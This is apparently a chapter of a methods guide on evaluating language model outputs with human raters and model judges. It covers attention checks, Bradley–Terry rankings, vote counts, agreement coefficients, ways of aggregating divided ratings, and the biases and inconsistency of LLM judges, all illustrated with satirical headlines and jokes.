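Good attention checks have an answer that doesn't depend on taste. After showing raters a headline about a man who discovers a new emotion, the evaluator can ask what he discovered. The evaluator can also look for impossibly short reading times and long runs of identical ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. That works for sorting interview quotes by topic, but testing raters on a joke that earlier raters all found funny would exclude people for having a different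 sense of humour. The evaluator should set the exclusion rules before looking at the ratings, and report the result with and without the excluded raters.

Since chatbots became common, even answers that seem attentive may not come from a person. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey with open-ended questions on two marketplaces. They found signs of language model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm individual cases, and people who paste in a chatbot's written answers might still choose their own ratings on a scale. But a gap that large is a good reason to choose the marketplace carefully, because an evaluator could otherwise pay people for judgments that come from a chatbot and could be bought more cheaply by using a model directly.

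Language models easily pass ordinary attention checks. Records of pasting and typing were more useful for detecting AI use, and so were open-ended attention checks. None of the 50 Prolific respondents whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, although few did even without that request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. An evaluator who collects only clicks could ask for a one-sentence reason on a few items and record whether it was typed or pasted.

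### From pairwise votes to a ranking

The usual way to turn pairwise votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each output a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If A wins 60% of its votes against B, then *a*/*b* = 0.6/0.4, so A is 1.5 times as strong. Only the ratios matter. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, of votes against it, even if nobody has compared the two. An evaluator can therefore rank forty headlines without collecting votes on all 780 pairs. With more votes than strengths, no set of strengths fits perfectly, so a program finds the ones that make the actual votes most probable. With those strengths, each output's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

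Leaderboards often report strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A strength ratio of 1.5 equals a lead of about 70 points. Ties need a separate rule. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, while Davidson's 1970 extension gives ties their own probability.

The formula assumes that one score per output is enough to predict votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found a small, consistent error. Votes between two versions of the same model were more lopsided than the scores implied, so a predicted 70% win rate would really be about 76%. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, which then decide the vote. Two versions of the headline about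 the new emotion, with and without "Properly", might do equally well against other headlines even though most readers prefer the shorter one. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The effect matters mainly when estimating how often a new version beats the old one, which is better measured by comparing the two directly.

#### When taste is divided

A much more serious failure occurs when groups of raters want different things. Suppose three equal groups rank three jokes as follows.

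| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Last third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Result | | A wins 67–33 | B wins 67–33 | C wins 67–33 |

Suppose joke A beats joke B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to be stronger than B, B than C, and C than A. If raters compare every pair equally often, each joke wins half of its votes overall, with 67% against one rival and 33% against the other. The fitted strengths are therefore equal, as they would be if the raters had voted at random, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

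Checking the win rates for each pair would reveal this cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) found that about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three outputs produce a cycle, so cycles are uncommon with three outputs but not extremely rare.

Win rates can also fail to show how divided users' tastes are. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A second population has ten equal groups whose rankings vary, but every pair of models gets the same votes as in the first. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models from *a* to *f* in both populations. If users then try the top three, everyone in the second population finds their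 favourite, while 40% of the first get the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different ranking rule. For any cut-off *k*, no more than roughly 1/*k* of users should prefer some excluded model to everything in the top *k*. The ranking for the first population breaks this rule at *k* = 3, because 40% of users prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*. Their method satisfies the rule only up to a constant factor and needs several comparisons from each user.

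Evaluators should collect more than isolated votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a proof that pairwise votes alone cannot identify different types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. An evaluator can ask for such rankings directly, or have each person compare all the pairs in a small set and record who cast each vote. In the example of the three jokes, either method would reveal the three groups.

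#### How many votes a comparison needs

Detecting a small difference between two models takes many votes. Lee's rule of thumb is that about 2.63/δ² votes give a 90% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Detecting a 60% win rate takes 263 votes, 56% takes 731, and 52% takes about 6,600. These figures exclude ties, so if 35% of votes are ties, detecting a 56% win rate takes about 1,125 votes in all. If a comparison of two joke-writing models shows no significant difference after 100 votes, that is therefore only weak evidence that people like their jokes equally.

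Ranking several clearly different systems can be easier. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the order of seven systems became stable with about 100 raters and the order of five with about 200. Rankings are less stable when the top systems are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing a few votes can change which model comes first.

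### More items or more raters?

With numerical ratings, an evaluator on a fixed budget has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. Suppose the evaluator pays for 500 ratings of one model's headlines, the variance in funniness between headlines is 1, and the variance between people's ratings of the same headline is 4. If *N* headlines each get *K* ratings, all from different people, the variance of the model's mean score is 1/*N* + 4/(*NK*). If the public is evenly split on whether an item is "funny" or "not funny", the estimated share who say "funny" has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of √(0.25/*K*).

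| Design | Variance of the mean score | Standard error of one item's vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 rater each | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 100 items, 5 raters each | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| 25 items, 20 raters each | 0.048 | 0.11 |

The second part of the variance is 0.008 in every row because each row has 500 ratings. Only adding items reduces the first part, so with the total number of ratings fixed, more items always make the estimate of the model's average more precise.

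The opposite is true when measuring how opinion splits on a single headline. With five raters, a headline that divides the public evenly still produces a 4–1 or 5–0 vote 37.5% of the time. With twenty, a vote at least as lopsided as 16–4 happens only about 1% of the time. Small panels also often miss small groups. If one person in ten finds a joke offensive, five random raters will include none of them 59% of the time, and twenty will include none 12% of the time. In simulations reported in *NUTMEG* (2025), recovering a minority's opinion took more ratings per item as the minority became smaller.

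Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same trade-off for the related task of testing which of two models better reproduces human ratings. They fitted a simulator to five sets of real ratings, on topics such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. One simulated model answered like the human raters, and the other did the same with added noise. They then simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and recorded which designs could distinguish the two models.

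For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best design depended on the measure. On the safety conversations, comparing majority votes took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per item, while comparing the full rating distributions took 500 ratings, with 80 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), who co-wrote the study, conclude in the Google Research blog post *Building better AI benchmarks* that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten are not enough for many common measures.

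With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. That may be enough to detect simulated noise, but six jokes are too few to judge a model's sense of humour. Pandita and colleagues also had no budget to test their designs on newly collected ratings.

Their simulator also treats every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of twenty, the number of ratings needed to compare majority votes rose from 500 to 2,500. On two other datasets, measures that use the whole distribution of ratings mostly worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item.

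For the 500 headline ratings, suppose half of the rater variance comes from leniency, the tendency of some people to give everything high marks. If the same five people rate all 100 headlines, their leniency doesn't average out across headlines, and the variance of the mean rises from 0.018 to 0.414. Twenty people rating the same 25 headlines give 0.144, so the design with fewer items is now better. Having 100 people rate five headlines each is better still, since it covers all 100 headlines five times and gives 0.034. When the same people rate two models, their leniency cancels out of the difference, so the problem mainly affects scores interpreted on their own.

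Some research favours rating more items over using more raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for large budgets under certain assumptions about yes/no comparisons. These findings don't conflict with the research that favours more raters, because a ranking of systems depends on averages, which become more reliable with more items.

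An evaluator can split a budget of 500 ratings to measure both the average score and how much people disagree. For example, 200 ratings could go to 200 different headlines, which gives a fair estimate of the average. The other 300 could go to 15 randomly chosen headlines, with twenty raters each, which shows how much people disagree about a typical headline.

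## Measuring and interpreting disagreement between raters

When twelve of twenty raters find a headline funny and eight don't, they may really disagree. Or some of the eight may have clicked the wrong button, missed a reference to last week's news, or thought the question was whether other people would laugh. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the split alone doesn't show which one is right.

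### Four sources of disagreement

Researchers have classified the causes of disagreement in several similar ways. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a 2015 scheme by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty that traces disagreement to the task, the text or the rater. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a finer division by Sandri and colleagues into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. For jokes and political answers, the most useful division is into slips, missing context, vague criteria and real differences of taste or value.

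A slip is a rating that the rater would not stand by, such as a 0 from someone who read the scale backwards. Evaluators can detect slips by having the same person rate the same item again later. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues for measuring this self-agreement as well as agreement between raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. Yet agreement between people was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, so slips can't explain much of the disagreement.

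Raters' inconsistency with themselves explained more of the disagreement in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022). When raters judged images again after five months, their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, while the correlation between different raters' scores was about 0.67. Dividing the second figure by the first, the usual correction for unreliable measurements, suggests that perfectly consistent raters would have had a correlation of roughly 0.85 with each other.

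Asking raters to score the same items again has drawbacks. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that it takes time and money, and that the extra work can make raters tired and careless. It also fails to catch a rater who clicks "funny" every time, since that rater is perfectly consistent. And a changed rating isn't always a mistake. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. When two raters scored the subset again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Random mistakes would not produce this pattern. The two raters had probably come to understand the scale in the same way, so the original problem was a vague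 criterion.

When context is missing, raters may disagree because they make different assumptions about it. For example, whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. An evaluator can test for this by adding the context and checking whether raters disagree less. If a headline parodies a senator's remark, a random half of the raters could read the remark before the headline, since explaining a joke afterwards tends to spoil it. If the headline's real readers won't know the remark either, the evaluator should use the ratings from the half who didn't see it.

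A criterion is vague when raters can read it in more than one way. If the question is "Is this answer about immigration balanced?", one rater may compare the space given to each side while another checks whether the answer includes each side's best argument. Asking raters what they took "balanced" to mean shows whether they read it differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to judge whether one statement followed from another and to explain their answers. They often disagreed because they were judging different parts of what the statement said. In about 13% of the data, people who gave the same answer had understood the text differently.

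When raters disagree because a criterion is vague, mistaking the cause for carelessness leads to the wrong remedy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and a review of earlier research, recommends retraining or filtering raters who make errors, but rewriting instructions that are ambiguous. Replacing raters does not help when the instructions are ambiguous, because the new raters also have to guess what they mean.

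Some disagreement remains even when careful raters have the same information and read the question the same way. For example, one person may enjoy deadpan headlines that another finds dull. These differences in taste persist after the raters explain themselves, and they sometimes follow groups, such as older and younger readers. A split between groups doesn't by itself show a difference in taste, though. American and Dutch readers split over "Cheesehead", for example, because of missing context. It is therefore best to rule out carelessness, missing context and different readings of the question before attributing a split to taste.

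In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three raters answered detailed questions about what toxic Reddit comments implied, such as who the target was. They then reviewed their answers for 47 of the English comments while looking at each other's answers. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, they agreed on at least 72% for every question. For one comment about an earthquake in Turkey, the raters' answers for the subject were Turkish Muslims, President Erdoğan and his government, and they decided that all three were right.

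Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that the raters recognised as valid but did not share. The sample was small and included only comments for which the raters had already agreed on the first few questions. People reviewing their colleagues' answers may also be too generous. Still, the exercise takes little effort and would work for a few dozen political answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

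Evaluators usually summarise disagreement with a single coefficient. Suppose ten raters judge three jokes as funny or not funny and split 9–1, 5–5 and 1–9. Ten raters form 45 pairs. On the first joke, the nine who judged it funny form 36 pairs that agree, so pairwise agreement is 36/45, or 0.80. On the second, each group of five forms 10 such pairs, so agreement is 20/45, or 0.44. Agreement on the third joke is also 0.80, and the average across the three jokes is 0.68.

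Raters would agree fairly often even if they ignored the jokes. Half of the 30 ratings are "funny", so two ratings drawn at random match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Fleiss' kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Expected disagreement is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the 30, without replacement, differ. Whichever rating is drawn first, 15 of the remaining 29 are the opposite, so this probability is 15/29, or 0.52. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.32/0.52, or 0.38. The difference between kappa and alpha shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

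*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains when to use each coefficient. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and estimates the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss' kappa is for larger panels, but needs the same number of ratings for every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing ratings, and on a scale from 0 to 6 it can treat a 5 and a 6 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 and a 6. This makes alpha the most practical choice for headline ratings from a changing group of people.

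Now suppose that all three jokes split 9–1. Raw agreement rises to 0.80, but 90% of the ratings are now "funny", so expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or −0.11, although the raters agree more.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Kappa depends on how well the ratings distinguish one item from another, and the three jokes got identical splits. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.76 for the same ratings. Both figures are correct. AC1 is high because most raters liked every joke, and kappa is low because nobody could use their ratings to pick the best one.

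### Why fixed cut-offs don't work for taste

Content analysts often require an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Other fields use 0.6. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) trace that threshold to a 1977 table by Landis and Koch, and argue that such cut-offs suited an earlier style of research, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines on a balanced set of texts. Agreement on subjective tasks rarely reaches these cut-offs. The paper reports typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for user satisfaction or preference.

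These cut-offs are demanding for jokes. Even in the most favourable set, where half the jokes are hits and half are flops, about 91% of people would have to give the same verdict on each joke for kappa to reach 0.67, and about 95% for it to reach 0.8.

An evaluator can also get kappa past a cut-off without improving anything. If the evaluator adds three irrelevant replies, which all ten raters reject, to the three jokes that split the raters 9–1, kappa rises from −0.11 to 0.80, although nobody has changed their mind about the jokes. A low kappa can also occur because the outputs are all about equally good, which is common when one strong model wrote them all.

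The average of many ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree little. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.30, the mean of twenty has a reliability of 0.90 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Requiring a minimum level of agreement makes more sense when raters apply a prescriptive rubric, because disagreement then means that someone erred or the rubric has a gap.

For descriptive ratings, Wong and colleagues suggest repeating the study with a second panel and comparing the results. They define a cross-kappa, calculated like kappa except that each pair of ratings contains one from each panel. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two panels' own kappas approximates the correlation between the panels' average scores with noise removed. If two panels each have a kappa of 0.36 and the cross-kappa is 0.34, the result is 0.34/0.36, or 0.94. The panels rate the jokes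 almost identically on average, even though individuals within each panel disagree a lot. If the cross-kappa were 0.09, the result would be 0.25, which would mean that the panels have different tastes or understood the task differently. Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers, whose average ratings of summaries were almost uncorrelated, would score close to zero.

Few evaluators have the resources for a full replication, but many could have a second panel rate thirty of the items. At a minimum, evaluators should report raw agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and how often raters used each label. James also recommends a confidence interval, which would be very wide if only three jokes were rated.

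### Turning a split into a score

An evaluator can drop items that raters disagree on, which narrows what the evaluation covers, or turn the ratings into a score in one of four ways. Suppose five younger and five older people rate a joke, and all five younger people but only one older person find it funny.

| Method | Result for this joke | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Funny | The larger side can speak for everyone |
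| Weighting by inferred accuracy | Funny, with high probability if the six usually side with the majority | The joke has one true label, and raters who depart from it are mistaken |
| Rating distribution | 60% funny | The raters resemble the audience and made few slips |
| Separate scores per group | 100% of younger raters, 20% of older raters | These groups are the ones that matter, and each has enough raters |

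Majority vote is simple and works well when most minority votes are mistakes. But it discards the minority's opinion when those raters simply have different taste, so a joke with a 6–4 vote gets the same label as one with a 10–0 vote.

#### Weighting raters by inferred accuracy

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key. They had medical records in mind, in which clinicians may record different answers to a question that has one correct answer. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and counts how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

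The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label. In a simplified version for yes/no ratings, each rater has a single accuracy *a*, and their vote has weight ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.2, 70% gives 0.85, and 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives 0.

This method works well for clinicians but badly for people with unusual taste. Suppose eight of ten raters like the same jokes and two prefer a different style. If the two disagree with the others on 30 of 100 jokes, the method estimates that they are 70% accurate and gives their votes less weight. If they disagree on 60, their estimated accuracy is 40% and their weight is −0.41, so the method counts a "funny" vote from either of them as evidence that the joke is not funny. More ratings won't fix this, because they only make the estimate of the pair's supposed error rate more precise.

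*NUTMEG* simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and varied how often the two groups held different opinions. As the groups disagreed more often, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions, but remained accurate for the majority.

Dawid and Skene's method is still a good choice for the factual parts of a rubric, such as whether a headline names a real person. For matters of taste, an evaluator who wants to give careless raters less weight should identify them by how much their scores change when they rate the same item again, rather than by how much they disagree with other raters.

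#### Keeping the distribution

Recording that 60% of raters laughed preserves information that a majority label discards. But Guerdan and colleagues point out that using the distribution of ratings as a target assumes that the raters match the people who will use the system, and that errors haven't distorted it. If a tenth of raters click at random, a joke that everyone likes will appear to have a few critics. In their study of model judges, they also show that forcing raters to pick one answer when they find both reasonable distorts the distribution.

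The Learning with Disagreements competition tests how well computer systems predict such distributions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which used four datasets, including one on irony and one on sarcasm. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Systems had to predict the distribution (50% for 1, and 25% each for 2 and 3), the individual ratings, or both.

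For irony at least, a predicted distribution of judgements is a poor substitute for asking people. The best system's estimate of the share of people who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, against about 26 for predicting the same typical distribution for every item. Predicting individuals was harder. The best system got 28.9% of their judgements wrong, against 31.6% for always guessing the more common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Results for sarcasm were better, and several systems clearly beat the simple guess at predicting individuals. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict new raters.

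#### Scores for separate groups

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to compare groups of raters directly. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A panel of 123 Americans, recruited to balance age, race and ethnicity, rated every conversation. The researchers then removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of all the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

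Which racial or ethnic group's raters agreed most with one another depended on how agreement was measured. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard, which would make their labels a poor guide to what the public considers safe. Aroyo and colleagues caution that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poor task design.

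Scoring groups separately requires enough raters in each group. In the *NUTMEG* simulations, a method that estimates one label per group recovered the opinions of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy from five ratings per item. For a 10% minority, it would have needed more than fifteen ratings per item. The method also assumes that all attentive raters in a group would give the same answer, which is rarely true of jokes. Using it to prepare real ratings for training improved predictions of how groups judge politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

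Demographics may be a poor way to group raters. In the Learning with Disagreements competition, the winning system improved a lot when given examples of each rater's earlier answers but hardly at all when given their demographics, although nationality and ethnicity did help another team's system. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how they agree with one another. For headlines, this might separate people who like wordplay from people who like deadpan, whatever their age. Grouping methods can find patterns in pure noise, so an evaluator should check that the groups still differ on jokes that weren't used to form them.

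### Should evaluators keep disagreement?

Leonardelli and colleagues note that researchers have questioned the idea of a single correct interpretation for over twenty years. Many, including Aroyo and Welty, have concluded that datasets should preserve disagreement instead of removing it. Some, including Abercrombie and colleagues, call this disagreement "label variation", a term that doesn't imply that anyone is wrong.

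The main argument for keeping individual ratings is that disagreement between raters contains information about the item. Two headlines can both average 3 out of 6, one because every rater gives it 3 and the other because half give it 0 and half give it 6. A satirical website should probably publish the second and not the first. Researchers who keep the individual ratings can also still calculate a majority label later, but they can't recover the ratings from the label alone.

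Majority labels can also make a system look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on classifiers that detect toxic comments. The classifiers' performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, once the researchers properly counted ratings from people outside the majority. This result seems to contradict the simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, in which single gold labels made a model look worse than it was, because the two use different standards. Guerdan and colleagues count an answer as correct if any reasonable reading supports it, whereas the toxicity research counts each rater's disagreement against the classifier. An evaluator has to decide which standard fits the task before claiming that majority labels are too harsh or too lenient.

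Even when raters disagree, people who make decisions need a single answer. A moderator must remove a comment or leave it up, and a leaderboard must put one model first. Gordon and colleagues accept this, but argue that someone designing such a system learns less from knowing that 40% of people find a comment toxic than from knowing who those people are and why they think so. No classifier can satisfy everyone, so its designers should choose openly whose opinions count.

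Jury learning trains a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four racial and ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws people from the dataset who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict. Because it predicts each person's rating separately, it doesn't treat all women, for example, as having one opinion.

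Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, choosing the mix of people whose ratings a model would predict. Compared with the raters in a large toxicity dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. The predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, against 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. Because the verdicts rest on predictions, real people of the same description might have answered differently. Guerdan and colleagues add that the method does not examine why groups disagree. Choosing a different jury changes the verdict but doesn't fix a vague rating question.

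Jury learning makes explicit a choice behind any single-number score, which is how to combine raters' judgments. Suppose each of model A's jokes amuses 55% of raters, while half of model B's jokes amuse 95% and the other half 45%. If the evaluator first gives each joke the majority's label, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. If the evaluator instead averages the share of raters amused by each joke, A scores 55% and B scores 70%. Averaging seems better for a general measure of how much a model amuses people. Offence may need a different rule, such as rejecting any joke that offends more than 10% of raters, because a majority vote would allow a joke that offends 40%. A leaderboard can still use one number, as long as its maintainers state the rule and release the individual ratings so that others can apply a different one.

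## Using a language model as the judge

If twenty people rate each of forty headlines, the evaluator has to collect 800 ratings, and 800 more for every new version of the model that wrote the headlines. A model judge can produce that many in minutes. Much of the work on model judges goes back to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions with follow-ups, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Two models each answer a question and its follow-up, and a judge picks the better conversation or calls a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with people's. They also warned that judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because the judge wrote it.

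How close GPT-4 came to the human level of agreement depends on the measure. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalysed 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had rated. GPT-4 matched the majority human vote 67% of the time, while individual people matched it 83% of the time. The gap was much smaller on Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.40 between GPT-4 and people and 0.48 among people. GPT-4 came fairly close to the human level partly because that level was low.

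### The judging procedure

A judge's prompt contains the original request, the output, the rubric and the format of the reply. For the satirical headlines it might read:

> Here is a headline written in the style of *The Onion*. Predict the average rating that regular readers of satirical news would give it, from 0 (not at all funny) to 6 (extremely funny). First explain in two or three sentences what works and what doesn't. Then give the rating on a separate line.

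The evaluator asks the judge model to predict how much the headline will amuse readers, because the goal is to measure their reaction rather than the model's own taste. With a prescriptive rubric, such as a publisher's rules on jokes about private individuals, the prompt should instead include the full written standard. In both cases, the prompt should omit the name of the model that wrote the output.

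A few examples can show the judge how the audience uses the scale. The audience should rate them, because examples rated by the evaluator alone would teach the judge the evaluator's taste. The evidence that examples help is mixed. Huynh and colleagues usually got better agreement with essay graders when they added context and three graded examples, but Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no gain from examples when their judges looked for factual errors in summaries.

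The judge should compare each pair of outputs twice, with the order swapped the second time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of jokes from models A and B, with these invented results.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A's joke both times | 36 |
| B's joke both times | 26 |
| Whichever joke came first | 30 |
| Whichever joke came second | 8 |

An evaluator would report that A won 66–34 if A's joke always came first, but that B won 56–44 if B's always did. Counting each verdict that changes with the order as half a win for each side gives A a lead of 55–45.

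A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text before it, so a judge's reasons can influence its verdict only if they come first. Even then, the verdict may not follow from them. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning about records of AI agents' work often contradicted its score, so they used a different Claude model for that task. Reading a few dozen explanations is an easy way to catch such contradictions, and it also shows what the judge rewards.

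**Reading the score.** The simplest way to get a score is to read the number that the judge writes. But before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability, and these contain more information. If the probabilities are 0.10 for a rating of 3, 0.55 for 4, 0.30 for 5 and 0.05 for 6, the weighted average is

0.10 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.3.

A judge model might give two headlines the same written score of 4, but one might average 3.7 and the other something different when each possible score is weighted by the probability the model gives it. The probabilities can therefore separate outputs that the written scores leave tied. Some developers don't release token probabilities. G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, worked around this by having GPT-4 rate each text 20 times and weighting each score by how often it came up.

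When the judge writes its reasons before its score, those reasons largely determine the score. The probabilities of the possible scores then reflect only one line of reasoning, so it is better to sample several complete replies. A 0.30 probability that the judge writes "5" also doesn't mean that 30% of readers would give the headline a 5.

**Repeated runs.** Developers usually let models choose among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on two tasks, which were deciding whether summaries contradicted their source articles and comparing MT-Bench conversations. The table shows how consistent each judge's verdicts were across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how accurately it classified the summaries.

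| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Turning off the randomness makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but that verdict is about as accurate as one from a single run with it on. Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test the leading commercial models, which may be more consistent.

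An evaluator can also combine the verdicts of a panel of models from different developers, in the hope that they make different mistakes. This doesn't always improve accuracy. When Dev and colleagues had models check 32 edited records of AI agents for rule violations, their best three-judge panel got 29 right, the same number as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone.

Each of these steps multiplies the number of calls. Judging all 780 pairs of forty headlines in both orders, three times, with three judges takes 14,040 calls. If each call uses 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the calls would cost about $63 in total at the price that Dev and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, most evaluators can afford the full procedure on short texts.

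### Known faults and how to detect them

#### Position and change between runs

Judging each pair in both orders also tests for position preference. In the invented example, the judge chose whichever joke came first in 30 pairs and whichever came second in 8. Random inconsistency would split these 38 changed verdicts about evenly, so the uneven split is evidence of a position preference. The total alone is not, because an inconsistent judge would also change many verdicts when the order stayed the same. Judging some pairs twice in the same order shows how much of the change comes from inconsistency.

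A language model that scores consistently can still be a poor judge. In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and two small open models scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score.

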